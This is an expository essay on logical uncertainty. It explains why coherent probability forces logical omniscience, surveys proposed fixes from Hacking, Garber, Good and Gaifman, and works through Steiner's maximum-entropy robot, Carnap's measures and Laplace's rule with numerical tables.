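# Probabilities for unproved mathematical claims, and how a reasoner can learn from their instances

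## What it means to be uncertain about a mathematical fact

A person is logically uncertain about a claim when the axioms and definitions of mathematics already determine whether it is true, but the person has not worked out the answer. For example, someone might have ten seconds to bet on the last digit of the trillionth prime number. The digit is not random, because the trillionth prime is one particular number, somewhere near thirty trillion, and anyone who counts the primes correctly will reach it. There is no time to count them in ten seconds, but there is time to notice that every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, since any other ending makes a number divisible by 2 or 5. Most people who got this far would think of no reason to favour one of the four endings, and would give each a probability of about 1/4.

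Mathematicians often have opinions about mathematical facts they are uncertain of. Yuan (2016) observes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that people give each possible value of the digit of π in position 10^100 a probability of about 1/10. Nobody has the computing power to find this digit, and no one has proved that the digits of π occur equally often in the long run.

Most proposed methods for setting such probabilities fall into two families. Proof-based methods use only proved relations between claims and are otherwise neutral, for example by choosing the most even distribution that fits those relations (maximum entropy). Learning-style methods extend patterns found in settled cases to unsettled ones. The two families differ sharply in how much weight they give to a thousand confirmed cases of a conjecture. Both start from the same difficulty, which is that standard probability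 theory, read strictly, does not permit 1/4 as an answer to the ten-second bet.

### Three kinds of open claim

Axioms are the sentences from which a piece of mathematics starts. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule of inference. A theorem is the last sentence of a proof. The axioms that matter most here are those of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers, which cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A sentence is independent of the axioms when neither it nor its negation can be proved from them.

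Mathematicians leave claims open for different reasons. For a remote digit of π, or the last digit of the trillionth prime, the only obstacle is the labour of calculating it. A known procedure would eventually give the answer, and the record of that calculation can be turned into a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA). So even before doing the calculation, we know that PA either proves or refutes "the last digit of the trillionth prime is 7", but we don't know which.

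A conjecture such as Goldbach's, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, comes with no such guarantee. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, a finite check exposes it, and PA refutes the conjecture. If it is true, PA may or may not prove it. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, is harder to test, because no single number could refute it and no finite list of pairs could establish it. Evidence still seems to accumulate. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that this result tempted them to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture. They then ask how much to raise it, a question that ordinary probability theory does not readily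 answer.

There are also sentences that the axioms do not settle. The best-known example is the consistency of PA, the claim that no proof from the axioms of PA ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. This claim can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA does not prove the sentence if PA is consistent, and does not refute it if PA proves no false sentences of the same simple type as the sentence's negation. Most mathematicians believe the sentence, and stronger axioms, such as those of standard set theory, do prove it. But a longer search through the consequences of PA will not decide it, unlike the question about the prime, which a longer calculation would certainly settle.

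### Belief as a price

The usual way to measure degrees of belief is through bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person with degree of belief p in a sentence will pay up to $p for a wager that returns $1 if the sentence is true, and will sell the same wager for $p or more. A Dutch book is a combination of such wagers that guarantees a loss by deductive logic alone.

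Suppose the ten-second bettor prices each of the four endings at 40 cents. A bookmaker sells her all four wagers for $1.60, and exactly one of them pays $1, so she loses 60 cents whatever the digit is. Prices of 25 cents each would avoid this loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability in general by arguing that a person whose prices break them is open to a sure loss.

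The other standard ingredient is a rule for learning. A reasoner starts with prior probabilities, meaning those she holds before the evidence arrives. When she becomes certain of some statement E, and E is everything she has learned, she moves to new probabilities by conditioning, a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out under the name of the simple principle of conditionalization. Her new probability for any sentence S is her old probability for S given E:

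P(S given E) = P(S and E) / P(E)

The rule needs P(E) to be above zero. If a reliable friend tells the bettor only that the digit is not 1, she divides 1/4 by 3/4 and now gives 7 a probability of 1/3. This calculation is fine as long as she treats the four endings as four possible outcomes, like the faces of a die. Problems arise when she must also take into account how the outcomes relate to the rest of arithmetic.

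### Coherence, and what Gaifman proved about it

A probability assignment over the sentences of a formal language is coherent when it obeys the laws of probability together with every provable logical relation between sentences. Yuan gives three conditions that suffice:

- A sentence that is true by logic alone has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent sentences have equal probability.
- For any sentences A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

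For a reasoner who accepts PA, one adds that every axiom of PA has probability 1.

We can describe such assignments using models of PA. A model of PA is a collection of objects, with its own zero, successor, addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms of PA hold. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Other models, called nonstandard, contain all the ordinary numbers and also elements larger than every ordinary number. Sentences that are independent of PA are true in some models and false in others. A theorem of PA is true in every model, and by Gödel's completeness theorem, any sentence true in every model is a theorem of PA.

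The representation result named after Haim Gaifman goes back to his 1964 paper *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, published in the *Israel Journal of Mathematics*. In Yuan's formulation, an assignment that gives probability 1 to everything in a theory is coherent exactly when some probability measure on the models of that theory matches it, so that P(A) is the probability that A is true in a model drawn at random. Scott and Krauss (1966) extended the work to languages with infinitely long sentences, and in their treatment ordinary logic is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Gaifman and Snir (1982) call the models "worlds". They stress that assigning probabilities to sentences is compatible with the usual mathematics of probability, since each sentence corresponds to the set of worlds in which it holds, and the probability of the sentence is the measure of that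 set. The language adds structure that bare sets lack, in particular quantifiers such as "for all n". Coherence alone does not guarantee what Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, call the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of such a universal sentence to equal the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts.

For example, suppose a reasoner spreads her probability over the models of PA so that the sentence "PA is consistent" holds in models of total weight 0.9 and fails in models of total weight 0.1. Then P("PA is consistent") = 0.9. If she later accepts that PA is consistent, she conditions on it by discarding the models where it fails and dividing the remaining weights by 0.9. This is a legitimate change of mind, and it may also change the probabilities of other independent sentences. The sentence 2 + 2 = 4 has probability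 1 before and after the change, as does the true sentence about the last digit of the trillionth prime, because both hold in every model of PA.

### Why every theorem gets probability 1

The same conclusion follows directly from the three conditions, without models, and this argument shows which assumption causes the problem. Let T be any theorem of PA. Its proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms. Let A be the conjunction of those axioms.

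1. P(A) = 1. Each axiom has probability 1, so each negated axiom has probability 0. A conjunction of finitely many sentences can fall short of 1 by at most the sum of the probabilities of their negations, and here the sum is 0.
2. P(A and not T) = 0. The proof shows that T follows from A, so "A and not T" is a contradiction. A contradiction is equivalent to the negation of a logical truth, and that negation has probability 0.
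3. P(A and T) = 1. By the third condition P(A) = P(A and T) + P(A and not T), which now reads 1 = P(A and T) + 0.
4. P(T) = 1. By the third condition again, P(T) is at least P(T and A).

A coherent reasoner gives probability 1 to every provable sentence, however long the proof is and whether or not anyone has found it. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. If the trillionth prime ends in 3, then "it ends in 3" is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner gives it probability 1 and gives 0 to each of the endings 1, 7 and 9. Assigning 1/4 to each ending is therefore incoherent, whichever digit is right.

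The second step assumes omniscience. It treats the reasoner as already knowing that T follows from A, when finding that out may be the whole difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose that digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is 7" is provable. Probability theory requires that a claim be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

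A coherent assignment can therefore give intermediate probabilities only to sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Yuan describes the uncertainty it can express as uncertainty about which model of PA is the true natural numbers. It is strange for this to be the only uncertainty allowed, since the ten-second bettor is not wondering about nonstandard models. The coherent probability of Goldbach's conjecture is 0 if there is a counterexample and 1 if there is a proof from PA, and it can lie strictly between the two only if the conjecture is independent of PA. A reasoner who does not know which of these holds cannot tell which probabilities she can coherently assign.

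Conditioning also cannot model how a mathematician's opinion changes when she finishes a calculation. Her opinion changes because she has thought for longer. A coherent reasoner would already have given the result probability 1, and conditioning on a sentence of probability 1 changes no probabilities.

### Ways out, and their costs

Some philosophers accept this result and hold that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience, which people fall short of much as they fall short of perfect memory. This keeps the theory intact, but it doesn't help the bettor, who has ten seconds and wants to know whether 1/4 is a better probability for 7 than 97%.

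The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, found this unsatisfactory. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 1967) begins with his complaint that someone who must risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that trying to do this would lead to paradox. One reason may have been that working out how much thought a problem deserves also takes thought, which has its own cost.

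The statistician I. J. Good was less worried. From 1950 onwards he argued for probabilities that change through reflection alone, without new observations, and he later called them dynamic probabilities. In chess, for example, the rules fix the outcome of a position under best play, but a player who has looked eight moves ahead may reasonably hold a different probability of winning from the one she held after looking two moves ahead. On this view, a reasoner's probabilities must respect logical relations once she has seen them. Good also proposed that a rational person should take the time and effort of deliberation into account when she maximises her expected gain, which is more or less the allowance Savage had asked for. He gives up the idea that every later opinion comes from conditioning a single prior. Probabilities can change between stages of analysis, and no general rule determines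 how.

Hacking addressed the betting argument, in which the bettor who prices each ending at 25 cents is open to a sure loss in the technical sense. If the digit is 3, a bookmaker can buy the wager on 3 from her for 25 cents and collect a dollar, but he can prove beforehand that he will collect only if he has computed the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with the general point that, under de Finetti's version of the test, a bookmaker needs only to know a logical fact that the reasoner does not. Hacking's remedy was to replace what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. She must give probability 1 to a logical truth when she knows it is one, but she may know A, and know that A implies B, without yet having inferred B. This seems a fair description of real people, but it is also very permissive, because someone who has thought about less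 is under fewer constraints.

Daniel Garber wanted to keep more of the original theory. In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out that scientists often gain confidence in a theory when they discover that it accounts for something they already knew, as Einstein did when he found that general relativity explained the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. If the old evidence already has probability 1, conditioning on it leaves the theory's probability unchanged. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) proposed that the scientist learns the logical relation between the theory and the evidence, and that "A implies B" should be treated as a new elementary sentence whose internal structure the reasoner does not see. The only rule connecting it to other sentences is that B holds whenever A and "A implies B" both hold.

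Suppose a reasoner is certain of A and gives "A implies B" a probability of 0.5. She must then give B a probability of at least 0.5, and could give it more if B might be true for some other reason. When she finds a proof that A implies B, ordinary conditioning raises her probability for B to 1.

In the discussion below Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield gives a mathematical case that works the same way. A student has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, in terms of the height and the radii of the two circular ends, and is 50% confident that it is right. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula should give the area of a flat ring, which the student already knows how to find. A correct formula must pass this check. Suppose the student assigned probability 0.1 to the formula being wrong but passing anyway. The prior probability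 of passing was then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and conditioning on success raises the student's confidence to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. Each step is standard Bayesian reasoning, but a coherent reasoner could not take any of them, because she would already have assigned probability 1 to every provable fact about the formula.

Garber's reasoner must still be omniscient about the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not". With 50 elementary sentences, a full truth table has more than a quadrillion rows. Almost nothing except the rule about implication ties the new sentences to mathematics, so the 0.5 in the example could just as well have been 0.01. Eells later found faults in Garber's arguments and in Hacking's solution.

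One can also shrink the set of sentences over which the reasoner has to be consistent. Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) does this by assigning probabilities within small, local collections of sentences. The bettor's collection might hold the four sentences about endings and the fact that exactly one of them is true. Assigning 1/4 to each is consistent within that collection, because the long chain of arithmetic that would refute it lies outside. A probability then depends on the collection, so the reasoner may have to revise her old numbers when she adds sentences. There may also be no single assignment over the whole language that agrees with all the local ones.

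De Finetti's notion of coherence was already weaker than the one defined above in a related respect. It required only that the prices a person has actually posted not expose her to a sure loss, so she did not need a probability for every sentence. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane start from this in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012). Someone who posts no price on a digit breaks no rule and has nothing to compute. That answers Savage only where the person is free to decline the bet. The ten-second bettor is not free to decline, and she is incoherent once she posts 25 cents.

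For such cases the same three statisticians had developed measures of how incoherent a set of prices is, based on the loss a bookmaker can guarantee relative to the size of the stakes. These measures treat some failures as worse than others, which seems right. But if one scores a single $1 wager, the ranking depends on the answer. Suppose one bettor prices all four endings at 25 cents, and another prices 7 at 97 cents and the rest at 1 cent each. A bookmaker can take at most 75 cents from the first bettor, whatever the digit is. He can take up to 99 cents from the second if the digit is 3, but only 3 cents if it is 7. Neither bettor can work out in ten seconds which of them has the better score.

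Garrabrant and colleagues identify a gap in most of these proposals. Relaxing the rules until someone has proved an implication permits uncertainty, but it doesn't determine what the probabilities should be in the meantime. The rules allow Hacking's reasoner to put 1/4 on each ending, but they also allow her to put 97% on 7.

### Three test questions

A method for reasoning about unproved mathematical claims has to give them numerical probabilities, and three questions are enough to distinguish the methods. Two of the questions concern a property Q of natural numbers, where a finite calculation can settle whether any given number has Q. The statement "9 has property Q" is then one instance of the general claim that all natural numbers have Q.

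- The digit question: what is the probability that the last digit of the trillionth prime is 7, for a reasoner who has no time to compute it?
- The next-case question: a reasoner has checked the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and found that every one has Q, and she knows of no proof that connects these cases with any other. What is the probability that 1,001 has Q?
- The universal question: on the same evidence, what is the probability that every number has Q?

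A coherent reasoner answers the first two with 0 or 1, and could do the same for the third unless the universal claim is independent of her axioms. Any other reasoner can be confident that the next number has Q without being confident that all numbers do. For example, someone who gives each new number a 99% chance of having Q, independently of the others, is nearly sure that 1,001 has it. But she gives a probability of only about 0.00004 that the next thousand numbers all have Q, and zero that every number does.

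## Probabilities from proved relations alone

Hacking and Garber loosened the rules so that the ten-second bettor could be uncertain, but their rules still allow her almost any number. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had made a similar complaint about the axioms of probability in *On Inductive Logic* (1945). A reasoner can use the axioms to calculate new probabilities from ones she already has, but they give her none to start from, except in special cases where the answer is 0 or 1. Carnap thought the axioms were useless in practice without further rules.

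One minimal rule is for the reasoner to prove what she can in the time available and then treat everything else as evenly as possible. Charlie Steiner, who wrote as Manfred on the forum LessWrong, proposed this in *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*. The question about the trillionth prime is his example, though in his version a robot replaces the bettor and wins a cookie for naming the right digit. Steiner wanted a general procedure that would leave the robot indifferent between 1, 3, 7 and 9.

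### Limited deduction, then the most even distribution

The procedure has two stages. In the first, the robot deduces theorems from its axioms until it runs out of time. Logical omniscience arises because implications carry probability 1 from the axioms to every theorem. Steiner keeps the laws of probability but limits when the robot can use an implication. The rule that "A implies B" makes P(A and B) equal to P(A) applies only if, say, the robot has spent less than ten seconds on deduction or is within a million steps of the axioms. He concedes that such a cut-off is ugly. It leaves the robot with a finite pool of theorems, which depends on how the robot searches. It might start with the shortest theorems and work outwards, or look for theorems that bear on its question.

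In the second stage the robot gives probabilities to everything it has not proved. Here Steiner follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who distinguished the laws that make probabilities fit together from the principles that supply new ones. The principle Steiner picks is maximum entropy. If m possibilities have probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the entropy of the distribution in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + ... + pₘ log₂ pₘ)

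Entropy is 0 when one possibility has all the probability, and it is largest, at log₂ m, only when all m possibilities are equally probable. Steiner sums up the appeal of the maximum entropy principle as "don't make stuff up".

If the robot has proved only logical relations, the second stage comes down to counting. Suppose it is considering N sentences. A labelling marks each of them true or false, so there are 2^N labellings, and every theorem in the pool rules some of them out. If M labellings survive, the most even distribution gives each of them 1/M. The probability of a sentence A is then

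P(A) = (surviving labellings in which A is true) / (all surviving labellings)

This robot treats an unproved sentence as a string of symbols. If it ran out of time before proving that 1 + 1 = 2, it would give that sentence a probability of 1/2. It still understands "and", "or" and "not", since it needs them to tell which labellings a theorem excludes. In this respect it resembles Garber's reasoner, and it faces the same enormous truth tables. Steiner reduces the work by having the robot calculate probabilities only for the few sentences it cares about, using a method that gives the same results as the full count.

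The robot may temporarily give a symbol string that in fact means "A and B" a higher probability than A. When a reader raised the issue of inconsistency, Steiner replied that this does no mathematical harm, because the robot has not yet proved what the string means. Once the robot proves how the two are related, it rules out the labellings that violate that relation.

Benja Fallenstein had already published a similar method, prompted by Gaifman's paper on reasoning with limited resources. Fallenstein took all the sentences of Peano arithmetic (PA) up to some enormous length and treated each way of labelling them true or false as a "logical world", although nearly all of these worlds are impossible. The method discards the worlds that contradict an enormous but finite list of theorems, and weights the rest equally. Fallenstein wanted it for programs that choose actions by proving what each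 action would lead to, and that have no basis for choosing when they find no proof.

A later LessWrong post, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, gives a compact version of Fallenstein's definition. A fair coin toss sets the truth value of every sentence, and P_D(s) is the probability that s comes out true, given that the results contain no contradiction of length D or less. As D grows, every provable sentence eventually reaches probability 1 and every refutable one reaches 0, while sentences longer than D stay at exactly 1/2. For sentences that the axioms do not settle, one commenter argued that the probabilities could converge only to 0 or 1, if they converged at all. The reply was that a symbol about which the axioms say nothing ought to stay at 1/2 by symmetry. The discussion did not settle whether a limit exists in general.

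### The digit question

The robot starts with ten sentences about the trillionth prime, "the last digit is 0" to "the last digit is 9", and no theorems about them. The sentences can be labelled true or false in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. Each sentence is true in half of these labellings, so each has probability 1/2, including "the last digit is 2".

These ten probabilities add up to 5, which leaves the robot open to a Dutch book. Each is 1/2 because the robot has not yet proved that the ten endings exclude one another. The problem resembles one in Carnap's *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955), but Steiner's robot does not contradict itself in the same way, because it counts labellings of all its sentences at once. Carnap considers a ball that must be blue, red or yellow. If "blue" and "not blue" get 1/2 each, and red and yellow share the second half, then red has probability 1/4. But starting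 with "red" and "not red" gives red 1/2. Carnap used this example to show that Harold Jeffreys's system of probability, which relied on such reasoning, was inconsistent.

Its probabilities change as the proofs come in:

| What the robot has proved so far | Surviving labellings | P(last digit is 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,024 | 1/2 |
| At least one of the ten sentences is true | 1,023 | 512/1023 |
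| Also, no two of them are true together | 10 | 1/10 |
| Also, the digit is not 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8 | 4 | 1/4 |

The first theorem removes only the labelling in which all ten sentences are false, so it raises each sentence's probability only from 0.5 to about 0.5005. The proof that the endings exclude one another leaves ten labellings, each with exactly one true sentence. The human bettor took this last step in her ten seconds.

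The robot can now choose. It wants cookies, and naming 1, 3, 7 or 9 earns it a quarter of a cookie on average. It has no preferences about arithmetic, so it doesn't need to assign a value to the prime ending in 7. Given enough time, it would finish the calculation and move all its probability to 3, the actual last digit of the trillionth prime.

So the method gives a definite answer to the digit question, the same one most people would give. It also gives usable answers at every earlier stage, which matters for a reasoner who may have to stop at any moment. But in the discussion below *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, one reader found the example too favorable to the method. Mathematicians have proved that, in the long run, primes are spread evenly over the endings 1, 3, 7 and 9. The robot had not proved this theorem, and its 1/4 agrees with the theorem by luck. The reader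 contrasted this with the number of different finite groups of a given size, whose last digit, he believed, follows no stable distribution. Without further theorems, the robot would still give each possible last digit 1/10, with no mathematical support for that answer.

### True theorems that lower the probability of the right answer

One might expect that a robot which proves more theorems always gets closer to the truth. Steiner set this as an exercise for his readers, and his own next example shows that the expectation is wrong. Take three sentences A, B and C, of which exactly one is true. The robot discovers this one piece at a time:

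| What the robot has proved so far | Surviving labellings | P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 1/2 |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4/7 |
| Also, A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 |
| Also, A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 |
| Also, B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 |

Suppose A is the true one. The second and third theorems are correct, but they lower the probability of A from 4/7 to 1/4 because each removes labellings in which A is true alongside something else. After the third theorem, A is true only in the labelling where B and C are both false, while B and C can still be true separately or together.

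The fourth theorem doesn't mention A, but it raises P(A) from 1/4 to 1/3 because it removes the labelling in which B and C are both true and A is false. A robot that updated its probability for A only when a theorem mentioned A would get the wrong number. The robot has to keep track of every sentence that its theorems have linked to A, and of the sentences linked to those. Keeping track of these links is a large part of the work the method requires.

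With ten sentences the effect can be much stronger. Suppose the robot has proved that at least one of the ten endings is correct, and then proves that an ending of 3 excludes each of the other nine, before it has compared those nine with one another. Only one labelling with 3 true remains, but 511 remain with 3 false, since the other nine sentences can take any values except all false. The probability of 3 is now 1/512, and each of the other endings has probability 1/2. The robot would bet heavily against the right answer because of nine true theorems. When it proves the remaining 36 exclusions, the probability of 3 rises to 1/10.

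Someone who conditions on the result of an experiment may by bad luck move away from the truth, although by her own probabilities she expects to move towards it on average. But that expectation covers experiments that could have come out either way, whereas a search for proofs can only turn up theorems, in an order that depends on the search. A commenter on Steiner's post had a similar worry, that the robot's guess would depend on which approximation methods came to mind, and that someone who knew the answer could talk it into a wrong guess. The calculation with 1/512 shows how this could happen with true theorems alone. A sensible search would avoid such a lopsided order, for example by proving in one step that a number has only one last digit, but the maximum-entropy rule gives no reason to prefer one order to another.

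### The next-case question

Steiner's second post, *A basis for pattern-matching in logical uncertainty*, describes a more serious limitation. He imagines telling the robot that 3, 5, 7 and 11 are "odd" without defining the word. The robot gives a probability of 50 per cent that 9 is "odd", and when the questioner objects that all the other numbers were odd, it replies that none of them was 9.

We can check its answer by counting. Five numbers have 2^5 = 32 labellings, and only two are consistent with the four facts. These two have equal weight, and 9 is "odd" in one but not in the other.

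The same thing happens with any number of checked cases. Suppose the robot has settled some instances of a property Q but has proved nothing that connects different instances. For any unsettled number, such as 1,001, each surviving labelling in which 1,001 has Q can be paired with the labelling that differs only in that 1,001 lacks Q. The second labelling also survives, because no theorem in the pool rules it out. Every surviving labelling belongs to exactly one such pair, so 1,001 has Q in exactly half of them, even if the robot has checked a thousand cases and all of them had Q.

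The robot's answer to the next-case question is therefore 1/2. Even after a thousand confirmed cases, it would accept an even bet on the next one and give odds of 1,023 to 1 against the next ten all having Q. Most mathematicians would think both outcomes more likely than these odds imply.

Caution sometimes prevents errors. One commenter on the first post gave the example of smooth structures, which are, roughly, the different ways of setting up calculus on a space. Ordinary n-dimensional space has exactly one smooth structure, up to equivalence, in every dimension except 4, where it has uncountably many. A reasoner who generalised from the other dimensions would be confident and wrong about dimension 4. Steiner replied that his robot would not extrapolate unless it could prove theorems connecting the dimensions. The robot avoids this error only because it never extrapolates without such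 theorems, and Steiner added that it would in any case handle a question with infinitely many possible answers badly.

### Adding the general claim as a sentence

An obvious repair is to also give the robot the sentence U, "every number has Q". The robot can easily prove that U implies Q(1), that U implies Q(2), and so on. The instances are now linked through U, so we might expect a confirmed instance to support U, which would in turn support the next instance.

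In the discussion of Steiner's first post, Wei Dai, a regular participant on the forum, worked out that the probability of U instead falls with each implication the robot proves. The probability of U begins at 1/2. When the robot proves that U implies Q(1), it rules out the labelling in which U is true and Q(1) is false. U is true in only one of the three remaining labellings, so its probability falls to 1/3. A second implication lowers it to 1/5 and a third to 1/9.

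In general, suppose the robot has proved the implication for k instances that it has not yet settled. If U is true, all k must have Q, which leaves one labelling. If U is false, the k instances can take any values, which leaves 2^k. (They may even all have Q, since the counterexample could be some number the robot has not considered.) So

P(U) = 1 / (1 + 2^k)

The next case has Q in the one labelling where U is true, and in half of the 2^k labellings where U is false:

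P(next case has Q) = (1 + 2^(k−1)) / (1 + 2^k)

If 1,001 is the only open instance under consideration, then k = 1 and the next case has probability 2/3. With ten open instances the probability falls to 513/1025, or about 0.5005, and with twenty it differs from 1/2 by less than one part in a million. The number of confirmed cases doesn't appear in either formula, so a robot that has checked a thousand numbers and one that has checked none will assign the same probabilities if they have the same number of open instances.

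Under this method, finding that 1 has Q doubles the odds of U. But the robot can use this evidence only if it has already proved that U implies Q(1), and that proof halved the odds of U, so the two changes cancel exactly. Checking instances can raise the probability of U back to 1/2 at most, and only once no open instances remain.

In practice U would do worse than that. Proving that U implies Q(i) takes one short step, while finding out whether i has Q usually takes a longer calculation. As the robot gets more time, it will tend to prove implications faster than it settles instances, and the probability of U will fall towards 0, even if every instance is provable. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* guesses that in Fallenstein's version, the probability of a general claim would converge to 1 if every instance were provable, but it gives no proof. Dai's calculation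 gives some reason to doubt this guess.

Steiner accepted the calculation, but remarked that after learning that 3, 5 and 7 are prime, the robot might at least be expected to suspect that all odd numbers are. He then half defended the result, arguing that a general claim has infinitely many more ways to be false than to be true. Another commenter objected that this is not so if one counts formulas, because a certain fraction of the properties one could write down, such as "0 = 0 × (some expression containing x)", hold trivially of every number. Steiner replied that the robot assigns probabilities without looking inside sentences, using only truth values and the relations it has proved between them. This describes the method accurately, and it is also why the repair fails, since whatever the instances of Q have in common is in their content.

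### Carnap's two measures and Laplace's rule

Carnap had studied the same choice of weights decades earlier, in a setting without any mathematics. He considered a collection of individuals, such as balls from an urn, each of which has or lacks some property. A labelling is then a complete description of which individuals have the property, which he called a state-description. Carnap assigned a positive weight to every labelling, with the weights adding up to 1. The weight m(S) of any other sentence S is the total weight of the labellings in which it is true. He used ordinary conditioning to take account of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* notes that he also justified the axioms of probability by treating probabilities as fair betting quotients. One choice of weights, the measure m†, gives every labelling the same weight, as Steiner's robot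 does when it has proved no relations between instances. Carnap thought that Ludwig Wittgenstein had meant this measure in the *Tractatus* but had not examined its consequences.

Carnap built his own system on a different measure, m*. It starts from the number of individuals that have the property, gives each possible number equal weight, and then divides that weight equally among the labellings with that number. For four balls, each of which is black or white, there are sixteen labellings but only five possible numbers of black balls:

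| Black balls | Labellings | Weight of each under m† | Weight of each under m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Carnap supposes that the first three balls are black, white and black, and asks for the probability that the fourth is black. Two labellings fit the evidence. Under m† they have equal weight, so the answer is 1/2. Under m* the labelling with three black balls has weight 1/20 and the one with two has weight 1/30, so the answer is (1/20) / (1/20 + 1/30) = 3/5. Black has been the more common colour so far, which raises the probability under m* but not under m†.

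In the "odd" dialogue, anywhere from none to all five of the numbers can be "odd", and m* gives each of these six totals a weight of 1/6. Only one labelling makes all five "odd", so it has the whole 1/6. The labelling in which only 9 is not "odd" is one of five with four "odd" numbers, so it has weight 1/30. Given that the other four numbers are "odd", the probability that 9 is too is (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/30), or 5/6.

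The same number comes out of Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each sunrise as an independent event with the same unknown chance p, and took every value of p between 0 and 1 to be equally likely beforehand. After s successes in n trials, the probability of another success is

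(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With four successes in four trials, this is 5/6. The two methods agree in general. If we average over all values of p, a particular sequence with s successes in n trials has probability 1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, s)), where C(n, s) is the number of such sequences. This is also the weight that m* gives to the corresponding labelling, so m* weights labellings as if someone had picked an unknown frequency at random and then used it for every case.

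m* gives a probability of 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%, that the next number has Q, but only 1,001/2,001, barely more than 1/2, that the next thousand all do. The probability that all the remaining numbers have Q approaches 0 as the collection grows without limit, so m* does no better than m† on the universal question, however many cases the reasoner has checked.

It also ignores the order of the cases. Carnap required inductive logic to treat all individuals alike, so that swapping two of them changes nothing. Both of his measures satisfy this requirement, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The requirement is reasonable for balls in an urn, but numbers come in an order, and their properties often depend on it. Suppose a reasoner finds that 1 has Q, 2 lacks it, 3 has it, and so on, alternating up to 1,000. With 500 successes in 1,000 trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability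 of 1/2 that 1,001 has Q, as does the robot.

### Must a reasoner who invents nothing learn nothing?

The robot in the dialogue defends its 50 per cent as the only honest answer for someone who does not make up information. We can set the argument out in steps:

1. A reasoner should not invent information, so her probabilities should reflect what she has proved and nothing else.
2. The probabilities that do this are the ones with maximum entropy.
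3. The possibilities to use when measuring entropy are the labellings.
4. If she has proved no relation between instances, all labellings that fit the settled instances therefore have equal weight.
5. With equal weights, every unsettled instance has probability 1/2, whatever the settled ones were.

The fourth step follows from the first three, and the fifth follows by pairing labellings, so anyone who wants to learn from cases has to reject one of the first three.

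The first is ambiguous. A reasoner may have relevant information that is not a proved relation between instances. The robot knows that someone has a definition of "odd" in mind and could write it down. Hardly any of the possible ways to label infinitely many numbers have a definition that someone could write down, so the robot could use this fact without inventing anything. When Steiner tells the robot the definition's length, it raises its answer for 9 to 65.1 per cent. He had suggested in the earlier discussion that people expect simple things rather than maximum entropy, and that they are often right.

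One of Steiner's commenters objected to the second step, arguing that a probability expresses knowledge. Giving a fair coin a 1/2 chance of heads means having a rough model of how coins bounce, and multiplying the halves for two tosses means claiming that the tosses are independent. The robot, he said, has no such model of Q. Steiner replied that higher entropy means greater ignorance, but this doesn't fully answer the point about multiplication. If all we know is that each of n instances has a 1/2 probability of having Q, the probability that they all have it could be anything from 0 to 1/2. It is 1/2 if either all of them have Q or none do. Maximizing entropy gives 1/2^n, the value for independent instances. A reasoner who doesn't know whether the instances are related therefore assigns the same probabilities as one who knows they are not.

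The third step seems to me the weakest, because which reasoner counts as more ignorant depends on it. For Carnap's four balls, m† has an entropy of 4 bits over the sixteen labellings and m* has about 3.64, so m† seems to represent more ignorance. If we measure entropy over the five possible numbers of black balls instead, m* has about 2.32 bits and m† only about 2.03, which reverses the order. We can't use "invent no information" to choose between the two measures until someone has decided which possibilities to count.

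The robot also holds some very confident beliefs when it gives every labelling equal weight. Before checking anything, it is about 95% sure that between 469 and 531 of the first thousand numbers have Q, and it gives a probability of roughly 1 in 10^301 to all thousand having it. If it then finds that they all do, it still gives the next number a probability of 1/2. A person who was unsure how common Q is would have raised that probability long before the thousandth number.

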